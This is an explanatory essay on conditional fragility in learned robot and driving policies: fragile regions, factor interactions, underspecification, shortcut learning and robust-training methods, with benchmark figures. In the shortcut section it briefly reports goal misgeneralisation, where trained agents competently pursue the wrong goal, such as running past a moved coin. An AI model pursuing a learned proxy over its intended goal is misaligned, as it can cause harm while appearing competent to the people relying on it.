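# Conditional fragility in learned policies: finding the conditions under which performance and constraint compliance collapse

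## What makes a policy conditionally fragile?

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose actions based on what it observes. A robot arm's policy turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and a self-driving car's policy turns sensor readings into steering and braking. Engineers used to write these rules by hand, but a learned policy is trained on recordings of people doing the task or through trial and error with rewards (reinforcement learning). Nobody can tell from the finished network where the policy will work and where it will fail, so its developers run it many times and report the share of runs that succeeded.

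A policy is conditionally fragile when that share is high but the policy still fails, or breaks a safety limit, nearly every time under some identifiable set of circumstances. Those circumstances can be ordinary. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), a report from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared cars that brake automatically for pedestrians with identical models that don't. The equipped cars had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes. Among the nearly 650 crashes with detailed records, the system cut the odds of a crash by 32% in daylight and 33% under artificial light, but made no difference at night on unlit roads. Emergency braking is a narrow function rather than a complete driving policy, and crash records compare fleets rather than count successes, but the pattern is the same, with a good overall result and no benefit under one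 condition.

### Conditions and rates

A condition, written $x$, is one setting of the environment, such as a particular friction, lighting, patient or opponent. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) write it as a list of values, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, one for each factor that the testers vary. They varied three factors for their robot arm: the object's position on an 11-by-11 grid, the table's height above the robot's platform (one, two or three inches), and the camera's viewpoint (one of three). These factors give up to 1,089 combinations, while they report that typical robot evaluations run fewer than 15 trials per task.

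A condition stays fixed for the length of a run. Reinforcement-learning researchers formalize this with the contextual Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes in detail. A context c is drawn from a distribution p(c), stays fixed for the episode, and determines the starting state, what the policy observes, how the world responds and what earns reward. For a policy that chooses medical treatments, the context is the patient; for one that drives a car, it includes weather, time of day and place. The operating distribution, P(x), is how often each condition occurs where the policy is in use. The usual objective in this framework is the expected return averaged over p(c), so researchers already average over conditions when they define a good policy, before they report any test results.

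Two runs under the same condition can end differently. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, write the outcome as c(x, Z), equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, where Z gathers all the randomness that the tester neither observes nor controls. The failure probability at x is the chance that c(x, Z) = 1 as Z varies. Depending on what one counts as a failure, this leads to two separate numbers, the success rate and the violation rate:

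$$s(x) = \Pr(\text{task completed} \mid x), \qquad v(x) = \Pr(\text{constraint broken} \mid x).$$

A constraint is a limit that must hold regardless of the task score, such as no collision or no payment without approval. In the simulated driving experiments of Uesato and colleagues, a failure was any collision with a wall, so they measured v(x). Testers estimate either rate by repeating runs at the same x. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tests whether learned simulators reproduce the failures of robot policies. It repeats runs at pairs of nearby conditions that differ in an object's position, orientation or size, since such a small change can turn success into failure.

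Either rate can be high while the other is low. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) lists a driving system that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, which breaks the law but still completes the trip. It also discusses robotaxis that stop when they meet a situation they cannot handle and get in the way of emergency crews. Such a car fails its task but obeys the no-collision rule. Whether it also raises v(x) depends on whether the constraints include a rule against obstructing fire engines.

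### The fragile region

Given a floor for success, $s_{\min}$, and a ceiling for violations, $v_{\max}$, the fragile region is the set

$$F = \{x : s(x) < s_{\min} \ \text{ or } \ v(x) > v_{\max}\}.$$

The mass of a fragile region F is P(F), the share of the operating distribution that lies inside it. Its depth is how badly the policy does there, for instance how far the average success rate inside the region falls below the floor. For violations, depth is the gap above the ceiling, and a region can be deep in one sense and shallow in the other. Depth can change over time. AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), a track test by the American motoring association, found that cars avoided the pedestrian dummy at night in 60% of runs, compared with 0% in its 2019 test.

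ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles that Koopman and Widen start from, defines severity as an estimate of the extent of harm to people in a potentially hazardous event. A region where a household robot drops the sponge nine times in ten is deep but has hardly any severity. Severity is high on unlit roads, where IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022) places more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes, whatever share of driving happens there at night.

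A region of failures is describable if a short statement about observable factors identifies it, such as "rain at night" or "near a stopped school bus", a condition that has caused problems for robotaxis. If the failures have no common description, the operator has no specific condition to avoid and the engineer has little to fix. ISO 21448, a companion standard for driving functions, calls a describable condition a "triggering condition", meaning a specific circumstance in which a shortcoming of the system produces hazardous behaviour.

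### Rain and night

Suppose a driving policy encounters rain in 10% of its runs and night in 10%, independently. It succeeds 10% of the time on rainy nights and 99% of the time in all other conditions.

| Condition | Share of runs | Success rate | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 81% | 99% | 43% |
| Rainy day | 9% | 99% | 5% |
| Dry night | 9% | 99% | 5% |
| Rainy night | 1% | 10% | 48% |

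Suppose a policy succeeds 99% of the time in most conditions but only 10% of the time in a region with 1% of the probability mass. Its average success rate is 0.99 × 99% + 0.01 × 10% = 98.1%, less than one point below the 99% it would reach without the collapse. In general, if a region has mass $m$, and success is $s_{\text{in}}$ inside it and $s_{\text{out}}$ elsewhere, the average is $(1-m)\,s_{\text{out}} + m\,s_{\text{in}}$. The region therefore lowers the average by at most $m$, even if the policy always fails there.

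The policy does well in rain by day and on dry nights but usually fails on rainy nights. Sorting the results by one factor helps a little in finding this pattern. Nine in ten rainy runs happen by day, so the success rate in rain is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 10% = 90.1%, against 99% in dry weather. The success rate at night is also 90.1%. From these figures alone, a tester would wrongly conclude that the policy is somewhat weak in rain and somewhat weak in the dark.

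Changing one factor at a time does worse. Suppose a tester starts from a dry day and tries adding rain, then tries a dry night instead. The success rate is 99% in both tests, so the tester finds no effect of either factor and never tests rainy nights, the one combination of the four that produces almost half the failures. With a floor of 90%, the fragile region there has a mass of 1% and a depth of 80 points.

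In the example, the effect of rain on the policy depends on whether it is dark. Interactions of this kind are easy to find in real cars. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) tested three models at 25 mph with a dummy in different outfits, under different levels of crosswalk lighting. With no crosswalk lighting and low beams on, a Mazda CX-5 slowed by an average of 30% for a dummy in black and 53% for one in a reflective jacket. At 20 lux the order reversed, with 84% for black and 62% for the jacket. Whether a reflective jacket helps therefore depends on the lighting. The average for any one combination of outfit and lighting may be noisy, but neither the Mazda nor a Honda CR-V slowed at all, at any lighting level, for reflective strips on the dummy's limbs. The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped short of the dummy in every run but one,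 so the fragile region is a property of the car's system, not of the road or the clothes. AAA found the same dependence on light in four newer cars. By day, with the dummy in high-visibility clothing, they avoided 95% of collisions. At night, the effect of the clothing ranged from better avoidance to complete loss of detection.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a robustness benchmark for robot-arm policies that map images and language to actions, tested for interactions statistically. It counted successes under each of two perturbations alone, under both together, and under neither, and a chi-squared test rejected the hypothesis that their effects are independent. This result shows that interactions are common enough to matter, but not that many of them are as strong as the one in the rainy-night example.

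Single-factor tables can be perfectly level, not just nearly so as in the rainy-night example, even when results are poor for a combination of factors. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) gives a toy case from automated decision-making in which men and women receive positive decisions at the same 50% rate, as do lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people, yet a subgroup loses out. One way to produce these rates is to accept all lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women and nobody else, with the four groups equal in size. Checking every combination is the obvious remedy, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes, leaving less data for each.

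### Neighbouring problems

A low average is a different problem from conditional fragility. A policy that succeeds 60% of the time in every condition is simply bad, and any decent test will reveal it. With a floor of 90%, its fragile mass is 100%, so the concept is no longer useful for singling out the conditions where the policy fails.

Evenly spread failure is harder to distinguish from conditional fragility because both can produce the same overall score. Compare the rainy-night policy with one that succeeds 98.1% of the time in every condition. When the second policy fails, the failure is due to chance and another attempt will almost certainly work, whereas another attempt by the rainy-night policy on a rainy night still fails nine times in ten. Not driving on rainy nights removes nearly half of the rainy-night policy's failures but doesn't change the other policy's failure rate.

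Conditional fragility is a claim about a set of conditions under which a policy fails, where the set has some probability of arising and can be described. Worst-case robustness instead concerns how badly a policy can do under any disturbance an adversary might pick, including pixel patterns that no camera will ever record. A single bad condition is enough to show that a policy lacks this robustness, however rarely the condition arises. Uesato and colleagues note that if a tester already knew the failure probability under every condition, the quickest way to get a failure would be to run the policy repeatedly at its single worst condition. Doing so would not show how large the surrounding failure region is or where it ends.

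Failures in places where nobody would use the policy, such as a warehouse robot on a beach, don't change the fragile mass, because P(x) = 0 there. These differ from failures outside the training data. If snow falls on the city every January, failures in snow count towards the fragile mass in full, even if snow never appeared in training. A condition's presence in the training data is also weak evidence that the policy will work there. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, points out that it is often unclear whether a modern robot policy is within its training distribution, or in a part of it dense enough to support reliable behaviour.

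### Choosing the thresholds and the factors

Someone has to choose the performance floor and the ceiling on violations, because the data don't determine either. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) explains why the ceiling can't be zero for automated driving. A car cautious enough to avoid every risk would give up the mobility it is meant to provide, so developers can only reduce risk to a tolerable level.

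The choice of which variables to record changes what the tester finds. Suppose the tester of the rainy-night policy records rain but not light. The success rate is then 99% in dry weather and 90.1% in rain. With a floor of 90%, there is no fragile region. With a floor of 95%, all rain is fragile, which is 10% of the mass, though nine-tenths of that is daytime driving, where the policy works well. Recording light too shrinks the fragile region to 1% of the mass and shows that its success rate is 85 points below the 95% floor instead of about five. Until light is recorded, it is part of Z, along with the rest of the unobserved randomness, so a systematic failure looks random.

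Conditions can be defined too narrowly. If they include every detail, down to the simulator's random seed, each failed run becomes its own condition with a success rate of zero. The fragile mass then equals the overall failure rate, 1.9% here, and provides no new information. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* leaves the seed out of the context because nobody controls that kind of randomness in the real world. A sensible working rule is probably to include a factor if someone could observe it or set it before the run, since the purpose of describing a region is to act on the description.

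The choice of score also affects which conditions count as fragile, since a minimum set on partial credit can identify different conditions than a minimum set on completed tasks. Liao and colleagues grade each run on a continuous scale, for example from 0 to 10, because they consider pass-or-fail scoring an oversimplification.

### When the average is the wrong quantity

A deployer should minimise the average failure rate if the mix of conditions stays as it was in the test, failures are comparable and can be added together, and everybody runs about the same risk. On this view, a robotaxi that crashes less per mile than human drivers should be allowed on the road. Koopman and Widen call this standard positive risk balance, identify it as the main one in the safety messaging of the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise, and find it inadequate on its own.

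A policy can perform better than an alternative overall and still perform worse under particular conditions. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, found lower accident odds for automated vehicles than for human drivers in most situations, including rain (0.335 times the human odds), but odds 5.25 times higher at dawn or dusk and almost twice as high when turning. Their method compares accident records with one another and does not count the trips without accidents in each condition, so it cannot be used to estimate v(x). Developers can still use the results to decide which conditions to investigate.

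The assumption of equal risk fails when some people encounter the fragile conditions more often than others. With the example policy, a night-shift worker who rides only after dark gets a success rate of 90.1%, or 54.5% in a city where it rains half the time. The overall rate of 98.1% doesn't show either figure. Some people may even be in the fragile region on every trip. IIHS points out that road workers and emergency personnel wear clothing much like the reflective strips that two of the three cars it tested never braked for. A rule can also shift risk between people while reducing the total. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes a hypothetical automated car that keeps a longer gap behind vehicles when a collision with them would be especially severe. That is sensible, but over time it could shift crashes towards smaller, cheaper cars and their owners.

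Geography can have the same effect. Koopman and Widen place 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents that the San Francisco Fire Department reported around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. It is also one of the busiest places in the country for emergency calls, so the count doesn't show that the cars behaved worse there on a given trip, but residents still face a concentration of incidents.

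Good runs don't offset bad ones when the harm is irreversible. A robot arm that drops a block can pick it up again, but Uesato and colleagues imagine a company that decides one at-fault car accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would then do better not to deploy any car that fails more than once in 100 million miles, and a car that succeeds on 99.9999% of its miles fails 100 times that often. An average that weighted each failure by its severity would capture this, but nearly all of that average would come from events too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. The expected-cost limits common in safe reinforcement learning have the same weakness.

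The mix of conditions also changes. If the same example policy runs in a northern winter, with rain in 30% of runs and darkness in half of them, still independently, rainy nights make up 15% of runs. The average then falls to 85.7%, although s(x) is the same as before at every x. Both location and season can change the mix. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes plans to extend operations to snowy cities like Denver and Detroit, and ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported a halt ahead of Thanksgiving storms and exceptional tides.

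A halt like that reduces the fragile mass without changing the policy, because the operator stops running it in the region. The operator therefore needs a description of the region and a way to detect when the policy is about to enter it. A pilot can decide not to fly into a storm, but Koopman and Widen argue that in a car with no driver, that decision falls by default to the automated system, which also needs an acceptably safe response if the weather changes during a trip.

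## Why can a policy with a high average fail under particular conditions?

Most training methods improve an average, so a failure that rarely comes up costs little. A region of mass $m$ lowers the average success rate by at most $m$, and a similar limit applies to the expected return, the average reward that reinforcement learning tries to maximise. Write $V(\pi,x)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under condition $x$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $V^*(x)$ for the best return any policy could get there. The difference between them is the policy's regret at $x$. If conditions come up in training as often as in use, the fragile region $F$ adds this much to the average regret:

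$$\sum_{x \in F} P(x)\,[V^*(x)-V(\pi,x)] = m\,L_{\text{in}} \le m$$

Here $L_{\text{in}}$ is the average regret inside the region. Total failure in 0.5% of conditions lowers the average as much as performing half a point worse in every condition.

Training also stops short of the exact optimum, at some policy within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove that some policy within that distance pursues a wrong goal everywhere if the conditions that separate that goal from the right one make up no more than $\varepsilon$ of training.

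The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, so experiments tested whether training produces one. A simulated mouse earned a reward for reaching cheese in a maze, and in most training mazes the cheese lay in the top-left corner. The trained mouse went to the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere, unless such mazes made up at least about 10% of training. The threshold was also about 10% in a task with keys and chests, but about 1% in a task where the mouse had to choose between cheese and a dish. A set of conditions can therefore make up a noticeable share of training and still be too small for training to fix the policy's failure there.

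Failing in a condition with a low weight barely lowers the average, but the low weight doesn't force the policy to fail there. If a policy can observe the condition and is flexible enough, the policy with the best average is also the best in every condition that occurs. This stops being true when the policy can't observe the condition. Suppose a robot can't sense how slippery the floor is. Jumping over a box always works on a normal floor and never on ice, while a careful gait works 80% of the time on both. Jumping has an average success rate of $1-m$, where $m$ is the share of icy floors, so it beats the careful gait whenever ice makes up less than 20% of floors. Training that perfectly maximizes average success then produces a robot that always fails on ice.

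### Many policies pass the same test

Policies that behave differently outside the test conditions often get similar test scores. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. Which model it returns depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training.

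Fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random seed averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, over twenty times as large. Accuracy on the standard test correlated only weakly with accuracy on the pixelated images, so it was nearly useless for identifying the classifiers that coped better with pixelation.

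Retraining with new seeds also helps identify the source of a defect. If a model must have the defect to score well on the available data, identically trained models should share it. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflect the doctor's judgment, so a model that ignored them would score worse on the held-out test. If the defect varies from seed to seed, models can fit the data equally well with or without it.

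Robot policies with nearly the same error on held-out demonstrations can also behave very differently on a real robot. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four copies of one policy, SmolVLA, to make a small robot arm pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. The copies learned from the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds. When they predicted the demonstrator's movements in held-out demonstrations, their errors differed by about 1%. On the real arm, they started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten runs. Held-out demonstrations can't contain this failure to start, because the human demonstrator always moved.

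Ten runs per copy is a small sample. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), the bench study that supplied Cowling's robot runs, retested identical policies at the same ten ball positions and found that the number of successes changed by two on average. The gap between 2 and 10 starts is hard to explain by that variation alone, and a test across all of SmolVLA's dataset sizes found more variation between seeds than chance would produce (p = 0.04). For ACT, another policy in the study, the differences between seeds were no larger than chance would produce.

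Among SmolVLA runs in which the arm did start, though, lower held-out prediction error went with higher success (a rank correlation of −0.81). At 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA and a second policy, π0.5, had almost equal errors and succeeded in 71% and 73% of the runs they started. Over all runs, SmolVLA succeeded only 38% of the time, against 73% for π0.5, and nearly all of that difference came from runs in which SmolVLA didn't start. The error therefore predicted success in the situations the demonstrations covered, but not in the one they left out.

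Underspecification also makes it harder to show that one training method is better than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds seed variation to the statistics of medical-imaging comparisons, which raises the amount of evidence needed to claim superiority.

### Shortcuts that usually work

A shortcut is a rule that relies on a task-irrelevant feature that coincided with the right action in training. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, produced one deliberately. They fine-tuned π0, a pretrained robot policy, on two sets of demonstrations, one pairing camera viewpoint A with instruction C and the other pairing viewpoint B with instruction D. When they gave the robot instruction D with the camera at viewpoint A, it carried out C, because it had learned to choose its action from the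 viewpoint and ignore the instruction.

The viewpoint and the instruction were each familiar, and only their combination was a problem, as with rain and night. A tester who checked each viewpoint with its usual instruction would find nothing wrong.

Xing and colleagues measure how much the irrelevant factor gives away using normalised mutual information, which is 0 when two factors are independent and 1 when each determines the other. For a dataset made of two equally large parts that share no viewpoints and no tasks, it equals

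$$\bar I = \frac{4}{C + 4},$$

where $C$ adds up the entropy, in bits, of the viewpoints and tasks within each part. With one viewpoint and one task per part, $C = 0$ and $\bar I = 1$, so the viewpoint reveals the task completely. With two equally common viewpoints and two equally common tasks in each part, $C = 4$ and $\bar I$ drops to 0.5.

More variety helps only if the factors vary independently. In a simulated test, Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, and success on new pairings of task and viewpoint fell to zero. On a real robot, success on new pairings rose from 0.2 to 0.75 when they added "bridge" data, which showed a third object from both viewpoints. It rose to 0.55 when they instead generated artificial views of the original demonstrations from the other camera's position.

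The motionless arms in Cowling may have a similar cause. Many demonstrations began with the arm idle before the operator moved it, so a policy that copied the demonstrator in the rest pose would often stay still. Cowling compares this to driving policies that fail to move off after learning from data in which stopped cars usually stay stopped. With the idle time left in, one type of policy failed to move at all in 96% of its runs. Cutting out the idle time reduced that to 9%, and in matched comparisons success rose from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70.

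A policy that learns a shortcut can skilfully pursue the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a video-game agent that earned its reward only by collecting a coin, which in training was always at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. It matters for constraints because an agent that still acts competently can do more harm than one that stalls. The LIBERO-PRO benchmark gives evidence that some robot policies replay memorised movements, and these policies may also be relying on shortcuts. Language models can pick up context cues from fine-tuning in much the same way.

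### Thresholds in the physics or the task

Some failures are abrupt because the physics has a threshold. A robot's foot grips the floor as long as its sideways push is no more than the friction coefficient $\mu$ times its downward push. A leg pushing at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical needs $\mu \ge \tan\theta$, which is 0.27 at 15 degrees and 0.58 at 30 degrees. Both angles are safe on a floor with $\mu = 2.0$, so training there does not reward the larger safety margin of the 15-degree push. If the 30-degree push is faster, training will favour it.

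*Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization* (Hiraoka, Imagawa et al., 2019) reports a case like this in simulation. A hopper, a one-legged robot, had to get past a box on a floor whose friction was usually 2.0 and occasionally 0.1. When trained to maximize average return, it ran with its torso bent far forward. This made it easy to jump over the box when friction was 2.0, but when it was 0.1, the hopper slipped and fell.

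The rules of a task can create thresholds too. Cowling's arm had 30 seconds per run, so a change that slows a run from 29 seconds to 31 turns a success into a failure. Errors also build up during a run, because each action changes the policy's next observation. A slightly misplaced grip can leave the arm in a position that no demonstration covered.

In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how steep such a drop can be by training a simulated running robot normally and then adding random noise to its observations. Its average reward fell from 5,751 to 901 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, and to 616 at 0.15, so most of the drop had occurred by 0.1. The same amounts of noise in the robot's actions reduced the reward much less, to 3,790 and 3,072. These are averages over runs, so they don't show whether every run got worse or some failed outright.

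### Priorities that seldom conflict

A policy often has to satisfy two priorities, such as finishing the task and avoiding a fall. Suppose it picks the action with the highest value of $A + kB$, where $A$ scores progress, $B$ scores safety, and $k$ is the weight on safety. If one action is best on both scores, the policy picks it for any positive $k$. Training therefore gets information about $k$ only from conditions where different actions score best on $A$ and $B$. If those conditions are rare, training can settle on almost any value of $k$ without changing the average much.

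Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, train robot arms with a reward that adds up five terms, including a reward for completing the task, a penalty for large or sudden movements, and a penalty for unsafe or physically impossible states. They report that performance depends little on the exact weights of these terms. We can therefore infer little from good performance about what an arm would do if it could finish the task only by moving unsafely.

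For Hiraoka and colleagues' hopper, getting past the box and staying upright are compatible goals at a friction of 2.0 but conflict at 0.1. Similarly, whether a robotaxi waits for a stopped school bus can depend on which priority its software ranks highest. When goals conflict, a policy can maintain its success rate by breaking a constraint, or obey the constraint and fail the task. An average of task scores counts the failed task as a failure but not the broken constraint.

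### Training for robustness

If the average is the problem, an obvious remedy is to train on something else, or at least on a different mix of conditions. The main methods differ in what they optimise:

| Method | Objective | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Maximise the mean of $V(\pi,x)$ over a broad training mix | A range for each factor and a way to sample it |
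| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | Maximise the mean of $V(\pi,x)$ over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of conditions | The training mix and the size of $\alpha$ |
| Robust Markov decision process | Maximise $\min_{x \in U} V(\pi,x)$ | A set $U$ of possible conditions |
| Worst-group training | Maximise the lowest group average of $V(\pi,x)$ | A list of groups |
| Minimax regret | Minimise $\max_x\,[V^*(x)-V(\pi,x)]$ | An estimate of the best possible return |

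Domain randomisation varies factors such as friction, lighting and object position between training runs. It can expose a policy to conditions it would otherwise never meet, and if the factors vary independently, it also breaks the correlations that shortcuts rely on. Yin and colleagues take a related approach, starting simulated runs from a wide range of arm and object positions, including half-finished assemblies. Their policies succeed from a much wider range of starting positions than the baselines do. But domain randomisation still optimises an average, as it did when used to train the mouse that ran to the corner.

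A robust Markov decision process ignores how likely each condition is. In the icy floor example, if $U$ contains both floors, jumping has a worst case of 0 and the careful gait 80%, so training selects the careful gait however rare ice is. To keep the calculation manageable, researchers usually let the worst condition vary independently from state to state. Training then optimizes the policy for a floor that turns slippery at exactly the wrong moments, which makes the policy even more cautious.

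If $U$ also includes a floor so slippery that no policy works on it, every policy has a worst-case return of 0, and the objective no longer favours the careful gait over jumping. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out more generally that worst-case training can still produce a wrong goal when some situations have a low best possible return. Minimising worst-case regret, the shortfall from the best possible return, avoids this because a policy has no regret where no policy could do better. They prove that if a policy can observe its situation and is within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case regret, its average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best under any mix of the situations considered.

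The practical versions of the regret-based methods did better than domain randomisation in most cases. In the corner task, every regret-based method learned to go to the cheese when only 1% of the mazes had it outside the corner. But the simpler method can only replay mazes it has already sampled, so it can't help if it never samples the revealing ones. In the task with keys and chests, one regret-based method did worse than domain randomisation because its estimates of the best possible return were poor.

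Worst-group training depends heavily on how the designer defines the groups. If the designer groups runs by rain alone for the driving policy that fails on rainy nights, the worst group is rain. But even training only on rainy runs would raise the weight on rainy nights from 1% to just 10%, which may not be enough. Grouping by rain and light together would target the failure directly, but the designer would already have to suspect that the combination matters.

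### How a tail average can miss a region

CVaR is a compromise between the average and the worst case, since it uses probabilities but averages only over the worst conditions. It can still be high when a policy fails in a small region. Suppose a policy always fails in 0.5% of conditions and succeeds 99% of the time in the rest. The worst 5% of conditions then consists of the fragile 0.5% and another 4.5% from the rest, so the average success rate in this tail is (0.5 × 0% + 4.5 × 99%) / 5 = 89.1%.

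| Conditions included | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| All | 98.5% |
| Worst 5% | 89.1% |
| Worst 1% | 49.5% |
| Worst 0.5% | 0% |

If the required minimum is 85%, a tester who looked only at the worst 5% of conditions would pass this policy. The same problem can occur in training. If 0.5% of floors are icy, jumping has an average success rate of 90% over the worst 5%, so CVaR training would still favor jumping over the careful gait. A smaller tail solves this but wastes data, because training on the worst 0.5% discards 199 of every 200 sampled conditions.

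CVaR also depends on whether the tail consists of conditions or runs. Hiraoka and colleagues, like many others, use runs, which mixes bad conditions with bad luck. For pass-or-fail tasks, CVaR over runs cannot reveal fragile regions. About 1.5% of the example policy's runs fail, so 70% of its worst 5% of runs are successes, and this figure would be exactly the same if the failures were spread evenly over all conditions. CVaR over runs is more useful when the return is graded, because a fall can then score worse than a slow finish.

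### What robust training gains and costs

Hiraoka and colleagues trained their hopper to maximise average return while keeping the average loss over the worst 10% of runs below a limit. The trained hopper moved with its torso upright. At a friction of 2.0, it hopped onto the box and slid across. At 0.1, it stopped in front of the box and didn't try to jump, so it still failed the task but no longer fell. If a fall breaks a constraint, the violation rate at that friction improved but the success rate did not. Across three simulated robots, the method did better in the worst 10% of runs than training only for average return, and better on average than methods that trained only for bad cases.

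In more recent experiments, training policies to be more robust lowered their normal performance. Li, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, trained simulated robots normally and then let an adversary make small changes to the robots' observations. A normally trained hopper's return fell from 3,081 to 79 under the worst of six attacks. Training against the strongest adversary raised the worst-case return to 1,001 but lowered the return without attacks to 2,101, a loss of 32%. On the other three robots, the loss was between 56% and 72%.

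Much of that loss seems to come from the difficulty of training rather than from robustness itself. Li and colleagues argue that a very strong adversary creates many poor solutions in which training gets stuck. They instead used an adversary that changes the policy's actions as much as possible, rather than directly minimising its return, and combined this with ordinary training. The hopper then reached a return of 3,684 normally and 1,340 in the worst case. Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, lost only 4% of its normal return, and its worst-case return rose from −213 to 3,181. These policies are still far from immune to attack, since the hopper lost 64% of its return under the worst one.

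Robustness to one kind of change also may not carry over to another. Gu and colleagues tested OMPO, a method designed for changing dynamics, and found that its performance fell significantly when they varied wind and gravity for one robot and body shape for another. Performance fell even though the robots had also trained under these changes.

Li and colleagues made policies robust with less loss of normal performance, but that result probably doesn't extend to conditions like friction. Their argument that the best normal policy can also be the most robust one depends on the disturbance never changing which action is best. A small sensor error may leave the best action unchanged, but ice changes it, since jumping is right on a normal floor and wrong on an icy one. A robot that can't tell the floors apart has to sacrifice some performance on one of them. In the example, the careful gait lowers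 success on normal floors by 20 points. Better sensing could remove that loss. Yin and colleagues give their simulated policy the last five time steps as input, and a walking robot with a similar memory might notice its foot starting to slip and change its gait before it reaches the box.

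## Which changes in conditions make performance collapse?

The most direct way to find which conditions matter is to change one factor, hold everything else fixed and compare success rates. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's next movements. Developers usually start with a model that already handles images and text and train it further on recordings of robots.

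Most of these studies start from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 40 tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a stove. The tasks form four suites of ten (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long), with 50 human demonstrations of each task. Many recent policies succeed in more than 95% of runs. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects shifted by amounts a person can barely see. A high score therefore shows only that a policy works in a very narrow set of conditions.

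### One change at a time

*LIBERO-Plus* applied seven kinds of change to the LIBERO tasks and tested ten policies. The table gives the average drop across all ten and the success rates of two.

| What changed | How | Average drop (points) | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Camera view | Moved around the scene, moved back or turned | 62 | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | Joint angles shifted | 60 | 37.2% | 6.6% |
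| Image quality | Blur, fog or distortion | 40 | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Object layout | Extra objects, or the target moved | 30 | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights or shadows | 30 | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Instruction | Reworded | 25 | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Background | New textures on walls and surfaces | 23 | 92.4% | 78.5% |

In the paper's main result, performance fell from 95% to below 30%. Six of the ten policies fell below 30% when the camera view changed, and three did when the arm started in a different pose. The paper calls these changes modest, but that understates the camera change, which could move the camera as much as 75° around the scene or to twice its usual distance.

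A policy's sensors affect which changes reduce its performance. OpenVLA-OFT uses two cameras, one facing the scene and one on the robot's wrist. When the scene camera moved, a version without the wrist camera succeeded in 16.8% of runs, compared with 59.7% for the original. It also did worse under new lighting. With the scene camera blacked out completely, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs. Blacking out both cameras reduced success rates to nearly zero.

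Training on changed conditions helped mainly with the kinds of change it included. *LIBERO-Plus* trained OpenVLA-OFT further on over 20,000 recordings with varied views, lighting, backgrounds, instructions, image noise and extra objects. Success under new camera views reached 92.8%, against 55.6% for a comparable version without this training. Success from new starting poses, which the recordings did not vary, was 30.3% against 21.7%. The training views differed from the test views by only about 5°, so the camera result is little evidence about views further away.

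### Policies that ignore what should matter

Rewording the instruction caused one of the smallest drops, apparently because the policies often ignore it. *LIBERO-Plus* gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and success in the Object suite barely changed. When the instruction named a different target in the same scene, success fell almost to zero because the policies usually carried out the original task. One policy, told to pick up the butter, picked up the alphabet soup.

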